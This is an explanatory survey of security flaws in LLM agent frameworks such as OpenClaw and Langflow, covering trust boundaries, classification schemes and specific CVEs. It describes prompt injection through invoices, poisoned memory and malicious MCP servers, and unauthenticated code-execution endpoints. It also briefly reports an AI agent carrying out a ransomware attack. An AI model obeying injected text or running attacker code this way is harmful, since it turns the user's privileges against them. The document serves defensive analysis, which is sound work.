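# Security weaknesses in LLM agent frameworks: authentication, default settings, credentials and sandboxing

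## What an agent framework does and where it must decide whom to trust

An agent framework is software that lets a large language model call tools and act on other systems. The model itself only takes in and produces text. The framework collects the user's message, adds instructions and background material, sends everything to the model and reads the reply. If the reply contains a request to run a command or open a file, the framework carries it out. Common tools include the command shell, the file system, a web browser, messaging accounts and online services such as databases.

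Much of the research on agent security concerns whether hostile text can steer the model into harmful actions. The framework also has flaws of its own, many of them familiar from web servers, such as a network address that accepts commands from strangers, a risky default setting or a password in a log file. These flaws matter more in an agent framework because of what the software can access. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that when an agent has access to the shell, files and stored passwords, one missing check can let untrusted input directly trigger a privileged action on the user's machine.

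### Libraries and installed programs

LangChain and LlamaIndex are agent frameworks that developers import as libraries into their own applications, and the developer decides what the application may touch. If a company uses one to build a customer-service bot with read access to a single table of orders, an attacker who takes over the bot can read roughly that table. OpenClaw, Nanobot and PicoClaw are finished programs that people install, with the planning loop, tools and connections to the host machine already in place. They run with the full privileges of the user who launches them, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so the agent can read, delete or send anything that user can.

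Anthropic's Agent SDK, a library that packages the loop behind the company's coding agent Claude Code, lets the developer control which tools an agent can use. According to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the developer lists tools that run automatically and tools that never run. In the default mode, a call to any other tool goes to an approval function that the developer supplies. If there is no such function, the SDK refuses the call. OpenClaw is much more permissive. Its *Security trust model* states that commands on the host run without approval prompts by default, and describes this as a deliberate choice for a single trusted operator.

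The distinction between a library and an installed program is not absolute. A developer can give a library every privilege on the machine, and a careful user can run OpenClaw under a restricted account. The two differ in who has to limit the privileges. A developer using a library faces that decision while writing the application, whereas the user of an installed program has to know that there is a decision to make.

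### OpenClaw

Much of the evidence on framework security comes from OpenClaw, a free, open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine and takes instructions through chat apps. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025. According to his renaming announcement, it began as a weekend project called "WhatsApp Relay" and was then called Clawd, a pun on Anthropic's model Claude, until Anthropic's legal team objected. It became Moltbot and then, at the end of January 2026, OpenClaw. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) gives the original release name as Clawdbot, so writing from those months may use any of several names for the same program.

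OpenClaw passed 200,000 stars (users' bookmarks on the code-hosting site GitHub) within weeks of its January relaunch, and *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (Cochran, 2026) called it the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, contained the work of 933 contributors, by OpenClaw's own count. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists products that other companies have built on it, including Tencent's QClaw, Moonshot AI's KimiClaw and Zhipu AI's AutoClaw. A flaw in the shared code can therefore appear in products with different names.

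OpenClaw features prominently in the evidence partly because many people have examined it. Its code is public, the program is popular, and researchers filed 470 security advisories against it between late January and mid-April 2026. Other frameworks may have fewer reported weaknesses only because fewer people have looked for them.

### One request, step by step

Suppose the owner of an OpenClaw installation sends it a Telegram message: "Find the latest invoice in my downloads folder and tell me how much I owe."

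The message first reaches a channel adapter, which connects the framework to one messaging platform. Suwansathit and colleagues count 15 adapters in OpenClaw. The adapter checks the sender against an allowlist, works out which conversation the message belongs to, and passes the message to the control plane, which OpenClaw calls the gateway.

The gateway is a long-running process that everything else connects to, including the owner's apps, the command line and "nodes". Nodes are devices, such as a phone or a second computer, that offer the agent functions like a camera, screen recording or location. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, the gateway listens by default on the loopback address, which only programs on the same machine can reach. A new device needs approval before it can connect, although the gateway can automatically approve direct connections from its own machine.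 Callers also present a token or password, unless the operator has chosen another method or turned this check off.

The gateway queues the message and hands it to the agent runtime, which builds the prompt. According to OpenClaw's *Agent loop*, the prompt is built from a base prompt, instructions from installed skills, start-up files and settings for the particular run. The runtime also adds the earlier conversation. A skill is an installable package of instructions and scripts, often by a third party, and Suwansathit and colleagues note that the runtime treats a loaded skill as a trusted source of instructions. To call the model, the runtime needs a key for the model provider's service, which it takes from the credential store, where a framework keeps its keys, passwords and tokens.

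To open a folder, the model has to return a structured request that names a tool and supplies arguments, such as a file path. The tool dispatcher matches this request to code and checks that the arguments have the right form. A well-formed request can still be harmful, so a permission gate has to decide whether the call may go ahead. In OpenClaw, plug-ins can block a tool call at this point. For shell commands on the host, a policy check compares the text of the command with an allowlist and looks up whether someone has approved it. With the default setting described above, OpenClaw does not prompt for approval.

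The tool then runs. Simple operations, such as reading a file or fetching a web page, happen inside the runtime's process, while the gateway passes commands for the host to a separate process on the user's machine. If the owner has set up a sandbox, the command runs inside a Docker container, a packaged environment meant to limit what the code can see and change. Without a sandbox, the command runs directly in the host's shell, with the user's access to files and processes. Some tools run outside the framework. For example, an MCP server is a program that offers tools or data, such as access to a database, through the Model Context Protocol.

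The invoice text now goes back into the prompt, and the model runs again. It may request another tool or write an answer. If it writes an answer, the loop ends and the adapter delivers the reply to Telegram. The runtime also saves the conversation, so text from this request can enter the prompts of later ones.

### The trust boundaries

In this example, the owner typed one sentence, but the model also received text from the invoice's issuer and the people who wrote the skills. A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass from a less trusted party to a more trusted component. Zhang and colleagues identify five trust boundaries in a local agent's runtime and define a yes-or-no check that the code must perform at each.

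| Boundary | What crosses it | Question for the code |
|---|---|---|
| Caller to control plane | Connections and commands from people, apps and devices | May this caller use this function? |
| Text to prompt | Messages, files, tool results, stored memory | Can this text safely sit among trusted instructions? |
| Model output to tool | File paths, commands, skills to load | Is this argument safe to execute? |
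| Tool to local resources | Operations on files and on the sandbox | Does the action stay within its permitted area and size? |
| Runtime to the outside | Web requests, log entries, error messages | Is this safe to send or write out? |

These boundaries exist only as checks that a programmer wrote. Every stage of the runtime has the same privileges on the host, so if one check is missing, nothing else inside the runtime stops the fault. Components that are sound individually can also be insecure together. Zhang and colleagues give the examples of a harmless skill whose set-up code the loader runs before the permission gate, and a sandbox that achieves nothing because the dispatcher resolves a file path outside it.

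OpenClaw uses "trust boundary" in a different sense, to mean a boundary around people. Each gateway supports one such boundary, which contains either a single operator or a team whose members trust each other. Everyone who can message a tool-using agent shares that agent's authority, and session identifiers only route messages and do not prove who sent them. People who distrust one another need separate gateways, preferably under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines.

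That policy determines which people to trust, but it leaves the five questions in the table open, because a gateway with one trustworthy owner still reads invoices from strangers. OpenClaw's stated design order accounts for this: operators should decide who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and assume throughout that someone can manipulate the model. If the model can be manipulated, the installation's safety depends on the framework's checks.

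### The vocabulary of flaws

Authentication means establishing who is making a request, and authorization means deciding whether the requester may do what they ask. The gateway authenticates a caller by verifying a token, and the permission gate authorizes tool calls. A program can do one correctly and fail at the other. For example, it might verify a guest's password but then let the guest change the owner's settings.

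A weakness is a type of flaw, and a vulnerability is an instance of it in a particular product. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is the standard catalog of weaknesses. Its entry CWE-94, for example, covers code injection, and an agent has this weakness if it evaluates an argument from the model as code. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number identifies one vulnerability, and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10. A CVSS base score does not measure how many installations are open to attack. In many of these cases, the most serious outcome is remote code execution, which lets an outsider run code of their choice on the machine that hosts the software.

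An OpenClaw advisory in OSV, a public database of vulnerabilities in open-source software, covers which settings the model could change in the gateway's saved configuration. OpenClaw used to block a list of forbidden changes. Version 2026.4.23 instead allows only a short list of permitted changes. The advisory rates the flaw as high severity, even though only the owner could reach the vulnerable function. Its reasoning is that the model is not a trusted party.

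Prompt injection is text in a model's input that makes the model follow someone else's instructions. A line on the invoice telling the agent to forward the owner's messages would be an attempt at it. Prompt injection exploits how the model processes text, whereas framework vulnerabilities are in the code around the model. In his January announcement, Steinberger called prompt injection an unsolved problem for the whole industry, and OpenClaw closes reports that show only prompt injection, with no bypass of a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. This is a reasonable way to sort bug reports, since patching the gateway won't change how the model processes text. It is less reassuring for users, because an injected instruction may not need to bypass anything if host commands run without approval.

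### Three design principles

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, but that designers could make flaws rarer and less serious. Of these principles, fail-safe defaults, least privilege and complete mediation apply most directly to agent frameworks.

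Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system denies access unless a listed condition allows it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If an administrator leaves an entry off a list of permitted actions, a legitimate request fails, someone complains and the administrator fixes it. With a list of forbidden actions, a missing entry lets the system allow something it should not, and nobody notices in normal use. OpenClaw repaired its configuration guard by switching from a list of what was forbidden to a list of what was permitted.

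Under least privilege, every program and user has only the privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from an error or an attack. An agent that reads invoices, for example, needs access to only one folder. The principle is harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant, because people install one without knowing what they will ask of it next week. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, propose tying privileges to the task. A permanent agent keeps the user's profile and creates a temporary agent for each job, which receives only the data the job needs and disappears afterwards. They present this as a conceptual design, and the component that decides what each job needs would have a difficult task.

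Complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that the system needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and that designers should be suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. An agent framework violates the principle if it checks callers at one endpoint but leaves a second route to the same tool unguarded, or if it keeps accepting an approval after the owner has withdrawn it.

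Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a violation is a reason to check whether a design's makers have accounted for the trouble. OpenClaw's default for host commands violates the principle of fail-safe defaults, but there is a case for it. The same 1975 list includes ease of use, because people misapply mechanisms they find difficult, and an owner who must approve every command on their own machine may soon stop reading the prompts. This defense works as long as only the owner can reach the gateway and only the owner's words reach the model. Authentication and careful settings can secure the first condition, but the second fails as soon as the agent opens the invoice, because the model then reads text that someone else wrote.

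## How the weaknesses are classified, and whether any are new

Zhang and colleagues counted 602 security advisories that OpenClaw published between the end of January and the middle of May 2026. Researchers sort the flaws into classes to find general patterns, and the choice of classes affects what the totals seem to show. Suwansathit and colleagues sort by component, and their largest class is the gateway. Zhang and colleagues tallied the CWE labels in an overlapping set of advisories, and their largest class is faulty authorization. Both tallies can be right, because a gateway flaw can also be an authorization flaw.

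### Three layers

An agent framework's code and settings can be divided into three layers. The system layer covers the processes the framework starts on the machine, the files it opens, the shell commands it runs and the isolation meant to contain them. The network layer covers the endpoints the framework listens on, the requests it sends and the protocols it uses, such as MCP. The configuration layer covers settings, their default values and stored secrets such as keys and passwords.

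A flaw belongs to the layer where a correct check or a correct value would have prevented it. If a file tool opens paths outside its permitted folder, the flaw is in the system layer. If the gateway never checks a caller's token, the flaw is in the network layer. If the gateway has a working token check that is turned off by default, the flaw is in the configuration layer. The two gateway flaws look the same to a stranger who connects, but they need different fixes. The missing check requires new code, while the disabled one requires a new default, which may not reach people who installed the program earlier.

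Attacks carried in text that the model reads don't fit into any of the three layers, because a malicious instruction in an invoice can pass through file handling, network code and settings that are all correct. Classification schemes that include the model therefore have classes that match none of these layers.

### How researchers built their schemes

In *SoK*, one of the earlier large studies, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) examined 529 vulnerabilities reported between January 2023 and October 2024 in 75 projects, from training software to chat interfaces. They used four categories of root cause. Poor control of resources such as files and network addresses accounted for 45.7% of the vulnerabilities, failure to neutralize hostile input or output for 25.1%, poor access control for 12.3%, and errors in calculation and exception handling for 2.6%. The rest fell outside these categories.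 Only 33 of the 529 were in orchestration frameworks, the group that includes LangChain, so the percentages mostly describe other software.

Suwansathit and colleagues used OpenClaw's architecture to list ten attack surfaces, the interfaces where an attacker can interact with the program, and assigned each of 470 advisories to one of them. The gateway has 121 advisories (25.7%) and the channel adapters have 119 (25.3%). The command policy, which decides whether a shell command may run, has 77 (16.4%), tool dispatch has 69 (14.7%) and the container boundary around the sandbox has 39 (8.3%). The other five surfaces share the remaining 45. Because the list came from the design rather than the advisories, it included three surfaces that had no advisories in February. By April, each had at least one.

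The ranking changed over time. In a February snapshot of 190 advisories, the command policy came first with 24.2%, but it then gained 31 advisories while the gateway gained 81. Some of that shift may reflect where researchers chose to look next. Much of the paper's analysis of recurring patterns still uses the February counts. For example, its discussion of channel adapters covers 35 advisories, although the April total is 119. Its explanation for the adapters' flaws may well hold for the other 84, but the paper does not show this.

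Their scheme's second dimension is the stage of an attack at which a surface is useful. The six stages are initial access, context manipulation, execution, credential access, privilege escalation and impact. All except context manipulation come from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' tactics. A grid marks the stages at which an attacker can exploit each surface. The gateway, for instance, is marked for execution, credential access and privilege escalation. The grid gives no counts, so it doesn't show how often each combination occurs.

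Zhang and colleagues derived their classes from STRIDE, a method Microsoft published for finding threats in a design. The name stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. They drew a diagram of how data moves through OpenClaw and focused on the points where user input enters, where work passes to tools, and where the agent contacts outside resources. At each point they asked what data an attacker could control, what privileged operation followed, and which component stood between the two.

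The paper excludes two of the six threats, repudiation and denial of service. Repudiation concerns audit logs, which the paper treats as a separate matter, and denial of service usually shows up only in a running program. The paper still includes advisories on resource exhaustion where the source code visibly lacked something, such as a size limit. It splits tampering into two classes because hostile text can enter a prompt or a hostile argument can reach a tool, and a check against one does not catch the other. The five resulting classes are prompt handling, tool and skill execution, permission and isolation, network and communication, and authentication and authorization, and they correspond to the five trust boundaries described earlier.

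An analyst classifies a flaw by going through the boundaries in a fixed order, from the prompt to the caller, and stopping at the first one where the missing check belongs. Suppose a program copies an untrusted web header into its log. The flaw goes under network and communication rather than prompt handling, even though the header is outside input, because the repair belongs where the program writes the log. The fixed order gives each flaw exactly one label, but when two checks are missing, the label depends on which boundary comes first.

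The third method starts from reported vulnerabilities. In *Security Debt in LLM Agent Applications*, Shen, Dai and colleagues collected 221 vulnerabilities in the 50 most-starred agent applications on GitHub, using the CVE database, the projects' advisories and their public issue trackers. The issue trackers matter because developers sometimes fix a flaw there without publishing an advisory.

Shen and colleagues had planned to classify the flaws by CWE label, but the 58 labels in the data worked poorly as classes. Several overlapped, including three for path traversal, in which a crafted file path leads outside the permitted folder. Some labels were missing and others were wrong; one code-injection flaw, for example, was labeled as missing authorization. They therefore regrouped the flaws by hand into 14 types. The three largest are code injection (48 cases), path traversal (39), and improper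 authentication and authorization (35). Code injection is also the most severe, with an average CVSS score of 9.24.

A separate set of labels records the root cause, meaning the component that contains the flaw and how an attacker triggers it. There are 16 root causes across seven components. The user interface has 95 vulnerabilities and the tools have 68. The most common root cause, with 52 cases, is that the application passes unfiltered model output to a tool as an argument.

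The security nonprofit OWASP (2025) published a top ten list of risks for agentic applications in December 2025 and designed the entries around real incidents. The first entry, agent goal hijack, cites EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts turned an AI assistant into a means of extracting data. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* summarizes each entry in a line. It describes tool misuse, for instance, as agents misusing legitimate tools because of ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges or poisoned inputs. A single incident can involve several entries, which is acceptable in a list of priorities but makes the list poorly suited to counting.

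Two literature reviews divide the subject into their own layers. *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks* (Xu and Chen, 2026) uses four, which follow an attack as it enters through the model's context, becomes an action, persists in stored state and spreads through connected services. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) uses seven, from the underlying model to governance, and adds a scale for how long an attack takes to unfold. Chu classified 116 research papers, so the totals show what researchers have studied, not how common the flaws are.

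### The schemes side by side

The table places the main classes of each scheme in the three layers. For Shen and colleagues' scheme, the classes shown are its types. Server-side request forgery, in their row, means making a server send requests that the attacker could not send directly, such as to a machine on a private network. Cross-site scripting means planting a script that runs in another user's browser.

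| Scheme | System | Network | Configuration | Outside the layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suwansathit and colleagues | Command policy, tool dispatch, container boundary, host operating system | Gateway, channel input, model provider, communication between agents | No separate class | Model's context, skill distribution |
| Zhang and colleagues | Tool and skill execution, permission and isolation | Network and communication, authentication and authorization | No separate class | Prompt handling |
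| Shen and colleagues | Code injection, command injection, path traversal | Authentication and authorization, server-side request forgery, cross-site scripting | Part of access to sensitive information | No separate type |
| OWASP (first five entries) | Tool misuse, unexpected code execution | No separate entry | Part of identity and privilege abuse | Goal hijack, supply chain |
| Xu and Chen | Tool and action | Part of ecosystem and automation | Part of state and persistence | Context and instruction |
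| Chu | Tool execution | Multi-agent coordination, ecosystem | No separate layer | Foundation, cognition, memory, governance |

On this mapping, about 52% of the 470 OpenClaw advisories concern the network layer and 40% the system layer. The remaining 8% concern skills and the model's context.

The configuration column is nearly empty, but unsafe settings can be counted in other columns, because a scheme organized by component files a bad setting under whichever component reads it. Zhang and colleagues' detection rule for a sandbox that is off by default belongs to permission and isolation, and their rule for an authentication function that allows access by default belongs to authentication and authorization. The published totals therefore cannot show what share of flaws comes from unsafe defaults.

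### One flaw under every scheme

OpenClaw can run a web browser inside a sandbox and let the owner watch it through a remote desktop. The remote desktop uses a VNC server, which transmits the screen and accepts mouse and keyboard input. Before version 2026.2.21, OpenClaw's start-up script launched this server without a password, so anyone who could reach it could watch and control the agent's browser.

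Accounts differ on who could connect to the port. Suwansathit and colleagues describe full graphical access from any host that could reach the machine over the network. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-32064* (2026), OpenClaw exposed the port only on the loopback address, so outsiders could connect only if the operator had exposed it more widely or had run the browser image on its own with broad access. The severity scores in OSV's *GHSA-25gx-x37c-7pph* (2026), 7.7 under CVSS 3.1 and 8.5 under CVSS 4.0, fit the narrower account because both are for a local attack.

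According to GCVE's *GHSA-25gx-x37c-7pph*, the fix replaced the raw password in observer links with a token and kept the port on loopback. It also added an audit warning for browser containers that publish ports beyond loopback. Operators had to rebuild the browser image and recreate their containers, because existing ones would not pick up the change.

| Scheme | Class for the open remote desktop |
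|---|---|
| Three layers | Network |
| CWE | CWE-306, missing authentication for a critical function |
| Wang and colleagues (2025) | Improper access control |
| Suwansathit and colleagues | Tool dispatch or container boundary |
| Zhang and colleagues | Authentication and authorization |
| Shen and colleagues | Improper authentication and authorization, with the root cause in the user interface |
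| OWASP | Identity and privilege abuse, loosely |
| Xu and Chen | Tool and action |
| Chu | Tool execution |

The CWE label comes from VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.2.21*. Most of the other labels come from applying each scheme's definitions. The schemes based on the kind of mistake agree that a check on the caller was missing. Classification by component is less settled. Suwansathit and colleagues discuss the flaw among 17 sandbox advisories under the heading of tool dispatch, but their February counts list 17 advisories under the container boundary.

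Under the ordered test that Zhang and colleagues use, the flaw's class depends on whether OpenClaw opened its port to the whole network by default, a detail on which the published accounts differ. The test considers the permission and isolation boundary, which includes the choice of network interface on which a program listens, before the boundary for callers. If OpenClaw had opened the port to the whole network by default, the test could have stopped at the permission and isolation boundary. Because the port was on loopback, the missing safeguard was the password, and the flaw belongs under authentication.

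The OWASP list fits worst. Its entry on identity and privilege abuse concerns agents that reuse, escalate or leak the access they hold, but with the open desktop, a stranger takes over the browser without the agent doing any of these things.

People apply even the standard labels loosely, as a later flaw in the same feature shows. OSV's *CVE-2026-43575* (2026) describes an authentication bypass in a helper route that exposed the credentials for the browser session, but the record's label is CWE-862, missing authorization. The affected versions begin with 2026.2.21, the release that fixed the missing password. Counting by CWE label would put these two closely related flaws in different classes, which is a reason not to read much into small differences between such counts.

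### The case that nothing is new

*LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* (Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct argument that the weaknesses are old. The researchers collected 295 GitHub advisories from January 2025 to January 2026 that mention language models or related software. The advisories carry 99 different CWE labels. Code injection is the most frequent, with 24 cases, followed by command injection and unsafe deserialization (rebuilding a data object from untrusted input in a way that can run code), with 22 each. The researchers found no evidence of a new class of implementation weakness specific to language models.

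Zhang and colleagues, working from the source code, similarly call the flaws in agent runtimes ordinary software faults that the agent's privileges make more serious. If they are right, developers already know how to prevent most of these flaws, even though general-purpose code scanners missed most of those disclosed in OpenClaw.

However, counting CWE labels is a poor way to discover a new class of weakness, because whoever files an advisory chooses a label from an existing catalog. A new kind of flaw would probably appear under the closest existing entry. The counts can show only that the existing labels are usable.

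But the catalog does change, and it already has an entry specific to AI, CWE-1426, for improper validation of generative AI output. In their 2025 study of the wider supply chain, Wang and colleagues placed 28 of the 529 vulnerabilities under it. If an application runs model-written Python code without restriction, the weakness could reasonably go under CWE-1426 or the older entry for code injection, so whether a survey finds anything specific to AI may depend on which label the person filing the report preferred.

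Shifat and colleagues are more cautious than their headline result suggests. They read 100 of the advisories by hand and classified them using another OWASP list, the 2025 top ten for applications that use language models. Supply-chain risk applied to 44, excessive agency (too much autonomy or too many permissions for the model) to 20, and prompt injection to 18. More than a third of the advisories needed several categories. The researchers conclude that the coding mistakes are familiar, but that a CWE label often records the defect in the code without describing how an attacker reaches it. They also find that the advisory format has no field for whether a model is involved.

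### When the attack has to go through the model

The argument from CWE labels relies on the assumption that the defect in a vulnerability's code is enough to determine its class. Shen and colleagues instead call a vulnerability agent-specific if exploiting it necessarily involves prompt management, the language model or retrieval (the component that looks up documents and adds them to the prompt). By this definition, 82 of their 221 vulnerabilities (37.1%) are agent-specific.

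Their counts of root causes indicate what the 82 consist of, since two groups of causes add up to exactly that number. Prompt management, retrieval and the model itself account for 20. Code that handles the model's output accounts for the other 62, with 52 in tools, seven in the parser that interprets the model's reply and three in the code that displays it. Most of the agent-specific flaws are therefore failures to check a value before using it, in code that could have had the same fault with any other source of input. This supports Shifat and colleagues on the nature of the mistake, but does not settle whether the remedy is also the same.

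Two flaws in the library LlamaIndex illustrate the difference. Both are SQL injection, in which an attacker gets a database to run SQL commands that the developer did not intend. In CVE-2024-11958, the retrieval code pasted the user's search text directly into an SQL command. In CVE-2024-23751, the model turns the user's plain-English question into an SQL command and the library runs it, so a user can prompt the model to write a command that deletes data.

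The standard remedy for SQL injection is to send the user's text to the database separately from the command, so that the database never interprets the text as an instruction. This works for the search function but not for the model-written query, because the model writes the entire command and the feature is meant to run it. The developer can still limit the damage, for example by giving the feature a database account that can read only certain tables.

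Classifying flaws only by coding error groups these two together, although they need different repairs. But Shen and colleagues' definition is also too broad. It counts the flaw in the search function as agent-specific only because of its location, though an attacker can exploit it without the model and the same mistake could occur in a library catalog. Removing all 12 retrieval flaws from the agent-specific group would go too far, and would still leave 70 of the 221, or about 32%.

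Suwansathit and colleagues make a different claim of novelty for their context manipulation stage, in which an attacker alters what the model reads so that it requests a harmful action. They argue that MITRE ATT&CK has no equivalent because the attacker does not need to run code or bypass a policy check. The policy engine receives a legitimate tool call and has no information about the text that prompted it. Only 11 of the 470 advisories concern the model's context, but that figure probably understates the problem because OpenClaw closes reports that show only prompt injection.

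A new stage of an attack would not contradict a finding about types of weakness, because a stage is not a type of weakness. The code that makes context manipulation possible can also fit an existing label. Zhang and colleagues wrote a rule for programs that copy a project folder's name into the model's system prompt without cleaning it, and labelled the rule CWE-74, the general entry for injection. The label fits, but cleaning achieves less here than elsewhere. Removing control characters stops a folder name from breaking up the prompt's layout, but it cannot stop a name that reads as a plain instruction, because there is no special character to remove.

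Chu goes further and says that some threats to agents have no direct analogue in traditional software security. One example is a document that corrupts an agent's memory and influences an unrelated session weeks later. This resembles stored cross-site scripting, where a script saved on a site runs when another person opens the page, possibly much later. Another example is a malicious MCP server that passes for a legitimate one, much as malicious software packages have done for years. The unfamiliar part of these attacks is that the payload can be an ordinary sentence, which a filter cannot recognize by its form.

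Much of the disagreement therefore comes from people using "new" to mean different things. If "new" means a new kind of coding mistake, the evidence favors Shifat and colleagues, with CWE-1426 as a borderline case. If it means a flaw that an attacker can exploit only because the program contains a model, roughly a third of Shen and colleagues' sample qualifies. If it means a flaw that the usual repair cannot fix, the candidates are mainly the 52 cases in which a tool receives unfiltered model output. Probably not all of those qualify, since a tool with a narrow purpose can accept only a short list of permitted values.

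The definition matters less for flaws that never involve the model, which make up 139 of the 221 in the sample from Shen and colleagues. OpenClaw's open remote desktop is one of these flaws. Its server should have required a password no matter what program was running inside the sandbox.

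## Endpoints that do not check who is calling

OpenClaw's open remote desktop is an example of CWE-306, missing authentication for a critical function. A program has this weakness if it does not check who is calling a function that should be reserved for known users. Some endpoints, such as login pages, have to accept strangers, so developers must decide which functions need an identified caller.

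The harm from a missing check depends on the function behind it. If an online shop doesn't require a login on its order page, a stranger can read the orders, but needs a second flaw, such as code injection, to run code on the shop's server. In many agent frameworks the stranger needs no second flaw, because the framework already runs code for its legitimate users. A commentator in SC Media made this point about Paperclip, a program for managing groups of agents. Its agents run system commands with full privileges, so only the checks in front of them keep an outsider from running code on the server.

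### Langflow's code checker

Langflow is an open-source tool, backed by IBM, for building agents by connecting components on a screen. Each component is Python code that users can edit and run. In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Sunkavally (2025), a researcher at the security company Horizon3, calls this "remote code execution as a feature" for anyone with an account, and notes that Langflow deliberately has no sandbox for the code. Sunkavally therefore considered several earlier Langflow CVEs questionable, since they seemed to assume that the attacker already had a password or that the owner had turned the login off. Sunkavally looked for a way to get in without a password when the login was on.

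Langflow had an endpoint that checked component code for errors and accepted requests from anyone. The vulnerability, now known as CVE-2025-3248, took a few minutes of reading the source code to find. To check a function, the endpoint executed the function's definition. Python evaluates some expressions attached to a definition when it does this, so an attacker could put code in those expressions. It does not run the body of the function, which may be why the design looked safe.

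Langflow 1.3.0, released on March 31, 2025, required users to log in before calling the endpoint. The endpoint still executed code, so a user with an ordinary account could use it to gain superuser rights. Sunkavally points out that ordinary users could gain those rights anyway.

According to Intruder's *CVE-2025-3248* (2025), VulnCheck labeled the flaw CWE-306, for missing authentication, and the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) labeled it CWE-94, for code injection. Both labels are accurate, but the fix addressed only the missing authentication. On May 5, 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the flaw to its catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used, under the name "Langflow Missing Authentication Vulnerability".

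Attackers were still using CVE-2025-3248 more than a year after the fix. VulnCheck has recorded over 15,000 successful attacks on its decoy Langflow servers through this flaw and two others. Noqta's *JadePuffer* (2026) relays a July 2026 report by the security company Sysdig about a ransomware attack in which an AI agent carried out every phase. The agent got in through CVE-2025-3248 on a server open to the internet.

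### Langflow's public flows

The owner of a Langflow workflow, called a flow, can make it public, for example to put a chatbot on a website. The endpoint that builds public flows therefore requires no login. OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026) describes a vulnerability in this endpoint, CVE-2026-33017. The endpoint normally loaded the owner's saved flow from the database, but it also accepted an optional parameter containing a different flow. If a caller supplied one, Langflow built that flow instead and ran any Python code in it with the full privileges of the server process. The attacker needed the identifier of a public flow, which appears in shared links. With Langflow's automatic login, which is on by default, anyone could also create a public flow and use its identifier.

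Requiring a login, the remedy from 2025, would not have worked here because it would have shut out the visitors for whom public flows exist. The advisory instead recommended removing the parameter, so that strangers could run only what the owner had saved. The endpoint could run both a saved flow and the caller's own code, and only the first was suitable for strangers. A reviewer could have correctly decided that the endpoint should not require a login and still missed the flaw.

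The advisory appeared on March 17, 2026, at 20:05 UTC. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) records the first attempt to exploit the flaw at 16:04 the next day, about 20 hours later, on decoy servers that Sysdig had set up within hours of the advisory. Over 48 hours, attacks came from six internet addresses. Four of them sent an identical test and probably belonged to one operator. The other two sent their results to the same server, which suggests that they also shared an operator.

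The early requests only tested whether code would run. Later ones listed directories, tried to install more software, and copied environment variables and configuration files. In a typical Langflow installation, these contain database passwords and keys for model providers and cloud accounts. The first theft of sensitive data came shortly before the 25-hour mark, according to SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* (2026). The servers were decoys, so this evidence is more useful for learning what intruders look for than for estimating how many organizations lost data.

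OSV's copy of the advisory, last modified 11 minutes after publication, includes a complete and tested demonstration of the attack. The attackers therefore didn't need to be as resourceful as Sysdig makes them sound when it stresses that no public exploit code existed at the time and that they worked from the advisory's description. The 20 hours are still a serious problem for operators, because organizations take a median of about 20 days to install a patch, according to Sysdig.

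Langflow had no working patch for this flaw. Its release notes announced a fix in version 1.8.2, and public vulnerability databases repeated this, but Engelberg and Ouzan (2026), in *Langflow CVE-2026-33017*, could not find the fix among that version's changes. The public exploit worked on both copies of 1.8.2 they tested, one from the Python Package Index (PyPI) and one from the official Docker image. On March 26, the only safe option they could recommend was a nightly development build.

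The fix came in version 1.9.0, which CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) dates to April 14, four weeks after the advisory. This was after CISA's deadline. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-33017*, CISA added the flaw to its catalog on March 25 and required action by April 8. CISA tells users to stop using a product if no mitigation is available.

Similar flaws kept appearing in Langflow. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48519* (2026) describes another route to code execution through public flows, fixed in version 1.9.2 in June. Its title calls the flaw unauthenticated, but its description refers to authenticated users. In August, the security company Field Effect reported that attackers were combining a login bypass with a code-execution flaw in versions up to 1.10.0. CrowdSec counted six Langflow vulnerabilities in CISA's catalog by the end of that month. On October 28, IBM disclosed two more that required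 no account. KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026) gives each a CVSS score of 9.8 and lists versions 1.0.0 through 1.12.8 as affected, with 1.13.0 as the only protected release.

These flaws do not all have the same cause, but they are all so damaging because Langflow runs the caller's code without a sandbox. Any request that gets past the login, or reaches an endpoint that doesn't require one, can therefore run code with nothing to contain it. Fixing endpoints one at a time does not add a sandbox.

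### The case for trusting loopback

Many frameworks run on a personal computer and listen only on the loopback address. Their developers often decide that no login is necessary, and there is a real argument for this:

1. Only programs on the same machine can reach a loopback address.
2. The user trusts the programs on that machine.
3. Therefore, a login would keep out only callers whom the user already trusts.

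The argument is strongest for a malicious program that already runs under the user's account, which can read the user's files and run commands without the framework. It could probably also find the framework's password if it is stored in a file. A login therefore adds inconvenience but little security against such a program.

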